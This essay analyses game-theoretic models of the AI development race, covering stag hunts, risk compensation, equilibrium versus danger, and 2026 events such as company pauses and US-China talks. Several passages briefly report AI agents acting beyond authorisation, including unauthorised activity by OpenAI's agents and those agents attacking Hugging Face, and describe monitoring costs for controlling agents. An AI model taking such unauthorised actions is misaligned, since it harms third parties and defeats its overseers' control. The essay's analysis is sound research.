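Promises can also be hard to check when the company that made them decides what counts as keeping them. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic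 acceleration". Players in a repeated game know when a rival has defected, but here well-informed people disagreed about whether a company had reached its own threshold.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his hope that the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

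Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An agreement on military decisions does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump told other leaders the same day that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

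The United States had also tried to slow China that week. On November 16 it tightened export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chip disputes remained unresolved after the meeting and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

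The talks therefore went ahead, but they are weak evidence of whether either government would hold back, because even two countries intent on racing would want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The incident channel could also make sabotage threats less dangerous by reducing false alarms, but the announcements did not set the threshold for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues' plan would require.

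### Why a company might pause alone

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the simplest form of the first view, in which a developer never gives up any speed while its rivals race. But a two-week pause gives up much less than staying at Baseline for the whole race, the only kind of restraint in the RAND game.

Suppose that OpenAI is level with one rival, and that being first is worth 80 points more than being second, as in the RAND example. After a serious incident, a short pause would lower OpenAI's chance of being first from 50% to 49%, an expected loss of 0.8 points. Another such incident would reduce its payoff by 10 points through lost customers, lawsuits and new rules. Repairs made during the pause would lower the chance of one by ten percentage points, an expected gain of 1 point. OpenAI therefore pauses, even though it assumes that its rival won't. It doesn't hold back throughout the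 race, because that would lower its chance of being first to 30%, an expected loss of 16 points, while preventing such an incident altogether would save at most 10.

The numbers are made up, but they fit what happened. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own incidents, and both ended, or began to end, once it had made repairs. The company had strong private reasons to make those repairs, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI could have done all this without expecting its rivals to slow down too.

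The new monitoring may be better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because it continues to use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. If its total computing power stayed fixed, the company could run only about 83% as much of this inference as before. But monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own agents, so a purely selfish company might still do it.

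The fourth view explains the timing rather well. A hack and a wave of public alarm changed what companies did and said within weeks, and employees organised the July statement. A forecaster who had fixed the payoffs in February, when Anthropic was dropping its promise to pause, would probably have missed all this. Defenders of equilibrium analysis can answer, perhaps correctly, that the incidents raised the companies' estimates of the danger, so they were playing a different game by September. But if analysts change the payoffs after every surprise, no event can count against their theory.

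### Why companies might ask for a joint slowdown

Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He writes that the companies seem to see this as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios also calls it one. But the situation Martin describes is closer to a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma, assurance about the rival would help only if it came with a penalty for racing.

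Players in either game would call for a joint slowdown, so the calls don't show which game it is. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies would have good reason to ask a government to help enforce an agreement, much as the July signatories did.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and isn't bound by. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing to hold back. If a willing rival would endorse the July statement 90% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time, an endorsement should raise the company's estimate only to 53%.

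Amodei's essay had some financial cost. AI stocks fell in the week after it appeared, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. These costs make the statements somewhat more convincing than a signature on a letter. But delaying a share sale doesn't slow research, and Anthropic was still planning to sell shares in November.

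The promise to admit evaluators would be more informative if it were hard to take back. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. This objection is strongest against an evaluator expected to stop a dangerous project. An evaluator could still help rivals trust each other just by reporting how fast each was moving, if a company couldn't quietly end its access. But Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of acceleration, so even this role would need rules about what evaluators may publish.

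A less flattering explanation is that established companies want to limit competition. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. Companies could have this motive without fearing a catastrophe. If c were zero in the RAND example, each side would get 60 whether both held back or both raced. If a joint slowdown also kept out new competitors, and this was worth 5 points to each side, each would get 65 and prefer the slowdown to a race. Either could still get 76 by racing alone, so they would want a government to enforce the slowdown.

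Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports, which would hold back foreign rivals. Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that, by Calvin's account, would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI system. Thezvi thinks the bill is stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

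Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly choices, including support for a California AI safety law, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, and reports that Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. Both explanations can be true, because an executive may fear superintelligence and still prefer regulation that suits his company.

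### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from a company that knew its rivals had slowed down. If evaluators inside several companies reported a joint slowdown, and a company that trusted the report still raced, racing would look like its dominant strategy. If companies held back once they had the report, and sped up again when it became unreliable, that would favour the stag hunt as a model of the race.

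A company's response to a rival's solitary pause would also be useful evidence. METR had access to Anthropic throughout OpenAI's September pause, so records from that access might show whether Anthropic sped up, slowed down or carried on as before. The pause lasted eleven days, which is probably too short to reveal much. A pause of several months would be a better test, especially if a company began it without having had an accident and risked losing its place at the front. OpenAI's pauses meet neither condition.

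To test the incumbency explanation, we would need to see which rules the companies support when safety and profit conflict. A company that mainly wants to limit competition should oppose a cap on the largest training runs if the cap leaves smaller competitors alone, and should support licences that are expensive for newcomers. A company that mainly fears catastrophe should accept the cap even if doing so means losing market share. Cheap talk is easier to detect, because a company that doesn't intend to hold back should resist evaluators whom it can't dismiss and who can publish what they find about its speed.

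## How equilibrium and danger come apart

If evaluators inside every leading AI company worked out which game the companies were playing, they would know whether racing was the only stable outcome, but not how likely racing was to end in catastrophe. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions. A modeller chooses the probability of a disaster and the harm it would do before looking for the equilibrium.

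### Risk is an assumption

In the RAND game, the shared cost c is an expected loss, so it combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A c of 20 could mean a 20% chance of losing 100 points or a 1% chance of losing 2,000. Both give the same payoff table and equilibria, but mutual racing is twenty times as likely to end in catastrophe in the first case.

Abraham and colleagues also apply this cost only if at least one country accelerates, so Mutual Baseline avoids it even though both countries are still building AGI. If building AGI at any speed had a further shared cost of 50, every payoff would fall by 50 and the equilibria would stay the same. With c at 20, mutual restraint would be worth 10 to each country instead of 60, but it would be just as stable.

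In their model, Roussel and colleagues choose the chance of catastrophe if both countries race. They set it at 15%, but they could also have chosen a different figure. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, that earlier surveys put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, and that all these studies face significant model uncertainty.

The estimated risk of losing control also affects whether countries race. Suppose the leaders of two equally capable countries value winning safely at 1, losing control at −1 and coming second at 0. A country that races alone has an 82% chance of winning. At a 15% risk, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, which is more than the 0.5 it gets if both pause, so racing is the only equilibrium. At a 31% risk, its expected payoff falls to 0.31, so mutual pausing is also an equilibrium. A higher risk estimate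 could therefore lead to a safer outcome.

The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model is another assumption. With the parameters used earlier, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing at any constant hazard below 0.5. Pacing can't last at a hazard of 0.01 or at 0.49, but two racing firms have a 1% chance of disaster in one unit of time at the first and a 39% chance at the second.

In a model of the AI race, the danger of a racing equilibrium depends on the risk that the modeller assumes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this assumption explicit by letting readers set their own probability of doom with a slider. Evidence for the risk has to come from outside the model, such as from tests of AI systems, records of incidents and expert judgement.

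### Safety gains spent on speed

Making the race less dangerous by cutting c from 20 to 10 in the RAND game can leave both countries worse off. If they were holding back, the cut removes the restraint equilibrium, so both race and each country's payoff falls from 60 to 50. If they were already racing, the cut raises each payoff from 40 to 50. The cut therefore lowers the expected payoff if there was more than a 50% chance that they would have held back.

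The cut does the most damage if it is just large enough to make racing attractive. With c at 15, each country gets 45 from mutual racing. Further cuts help, but the countries don't get back to 60 until the danger is gone.

Developers can also spend a safety gain by going further before they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh have firms stop developing when the hazard outweighs the proportional growth in their profits. The following example uses their stopping rule with made-up profits. Let t be how far a firm has developed its technology, and let its profits be proportional to 1 + t, reduced by some factor that depends on its rival's progress. Its profits then grow at the proportional rate 1/(1 + t), so with a constant hazard λ, both firms stop when

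1/(1 + t) = λ.

| Hazard λ | Level at which both firms stop | Chance of disaster before they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 59% |

Each row describes a technology that is safer to develop than the one above it, yet the total danger rises because the firms develop it so much further. They accept the extra risk for the extra profit, but people who share the risk and not the profit would have no reason to accept it. The result depends on profits continuing to grow. If profits stopped growing at level 3, cutting the hazard from 0.25 to 0.1 would lower the chance of disaster from 53% to 26%.

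In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this effect risk compensation and work out when it happens between states. In their model, two states compete to be first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 it can win without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the two states. Since e is below 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

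In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. Each use of the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and they vary the risk of using the most powerful version. If that risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to use their most powerful versions immediately. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.

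Solving the model with their settings gives the chance that the race ends in disaster. The table uses the safest equilibrium in each case, as their analysis does.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do at first | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | both wait | 3.7% |
| 18% | the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits | 9.4% |
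| 15% | both use their most powerful versions | 16.0% |
| 5% | both use their most powerful versions | 5.3% |

Lowering the risk from 22% to 15% makes disaster more than four times as likely. It also leaves both states worse off, raising the leader's expected loss from 0.10 to 0.17 and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.41. Even when the risk is lowered to 5%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

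Stafford and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for evenly matched states if the weaker version works moderately well and its own risk is low enough. Their calculations suggest that it also exists when one state is ahead. The effect still holds with more than two states, or when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it.

Higher enmity makes safety improvements more likely to help. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, level rivals have no equilibrium in which they hold back when the risk is below about a third. They would already be using their most powerful versions at a risk of 22%, so lowering the risk to 15% would reduce their chance of disaster from 23% to 16%.

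Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can make a powerful weapon much safer, or work on a weaker version that states might use instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held off fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them to field these weapons while serious risks remained.

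This advice would be hard to follow, because a researcher would need to know that rivals were holding back and that they were doing so because of the danger. At a risk of 22%, level rivals might also end up in a more dangerous equilibrium, where both use their most powerful versions only because each expects the other to. Safety research would help in that case. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the effect of safety research also depends on what it changes, since a lower hazard favours racing while faster safety progress favours pacing.

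### Stable restraint can still fail

An agreement can fail by accident even if no government has a reason to break it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, and pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. Stafford and colleagues cite both as examples of the risks the rivals took. Neither superpower wanted a false alarm, so we couldn't discover the danger by asking whether either would gain from attacking.

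Small annual risks also add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agreement to restrain AI has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance that it fails within 50 years is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

The chance that an agreement fails within ten years, about as long as the delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, is 10%. If the failure restarted a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be about 6% over 50 years.

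The length of the dangerous period can matter more than the annual risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development may raise the risk per period and still lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety.

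For example, suppose a dangerous stage would last 50 years with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 39%. If faster development doubled the annual risk but ended the stage after ten years, the total would be 18%. If it instead raised the annual risk to 5% over the same ten years, the total would be 40%, so the extra speed would not have reduced the risk.

This argument holds only if the next stage is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself contributes to the risk. The race to AGI may well be one, because racing developers gain speed by giving up precautions. Still, a slower path isn't necessarily safer if it means spending decades in a dangerous position.

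### Danger before equilibrium

A catastrophe can also happen while players are still misjudging each other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that a state may overestimate its rival's capability, invest too much in its own, and so raise the risk. One of their examples is the race for the first atomic bomb.

Such a mistake can have a large effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With enmity of 0.8, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.08, it lowers its safety to 0.1. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 90%. It would have chosen differently if it had known its rival's true position, so this isn't an equilibrium of the game with known capabilities.

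Some dangers don't come from anyone's strategy. For example, no company decided that OpenAI's agents should attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Organisations are also prone to accidents when a technology is new. Stafford and colleagues report that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War. They also quote Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's prediction that military AI will be riskiest immediately after it makes something new possible. If so, the danger could be greatest before governments have learned how their rivals will respond.

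A catastrophe may therefore end the game long before play reaches any long-run attractor. In models with rare mistakes, play could take thousands of years to move from one equilibrium to another. If racing had a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 years of it would be about one in 23,000, so the equilibrium that play would eventually favour would hardly matter to the people living through the race.

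### From an equilibrium to a forecast of danger

To forecast danger, an analyst needs an estimate of the hazard, a time span, a starting point and a rule of adjustment as well as an equilibrium. We can see how much each matters in the RAND game with c = 20. Let p be the probability that each country chooses Baseline at any moment, and suppose disaster arrives at a fixed annual rate whenever at least one country accelerates. The replicator equation moves p towards 1 if it starts above 0.8 and towards 0 if it starts below. Suppose p takes about eight years to rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

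The last column uses smooth best-response adjustment instead, which takes the same eight years but doesn't slow down near the boundary. Each percentage is the chance of disaster within ten years.

| Starting p | Where play is heading | Replicator, 1% annual hazard | Replicator, 10% annual hazard | Best response, 10% annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | restraint | 0.7% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.81 | restraint | 3% | 24% | 11% |
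| 0.70 | racing | 8% | 59% | 60% |

The payoffs are the same throughout, since a larger loss can offset a lower hazard. Countries that start at p = 0.81 and countries that start at p = 0.9 both move toward mutual restraint, but under the replicator equation those that start at 0.81 face more than three times the danger on the way. Because p changes slowly near the boundary, they spend years in which one or both are often racing. Under best-response adjustment, they leave the boundary faster and the danger is less than half as great.

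The time span matters most for countries that end up racing. With a 1% hazard, their chance of disaster rises from 8% over 10 years to 39% over 50. For countries that start at 0.9, the chance stays at about 0.7%, but only because mutual restraint carries no risk in this game.

The starting point can matter even if the players never change their strategies. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the most powerful version of a state's technology carries an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, and the weaker version 1%. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the weaker version has a 14% chance per attempt of ending the race, by victory or disaster. If both states start at level 2, both use the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is 7%.

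If one side starts a level behind, the chance of disaster is 41%. The laggard's technology has only a 3% chance of winning per attempt and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard uses it anyway, because losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. If enmity were 0.5 instead, the laggard would wait until it caught up, and the chance of disaster would be about 7% from either starting point.
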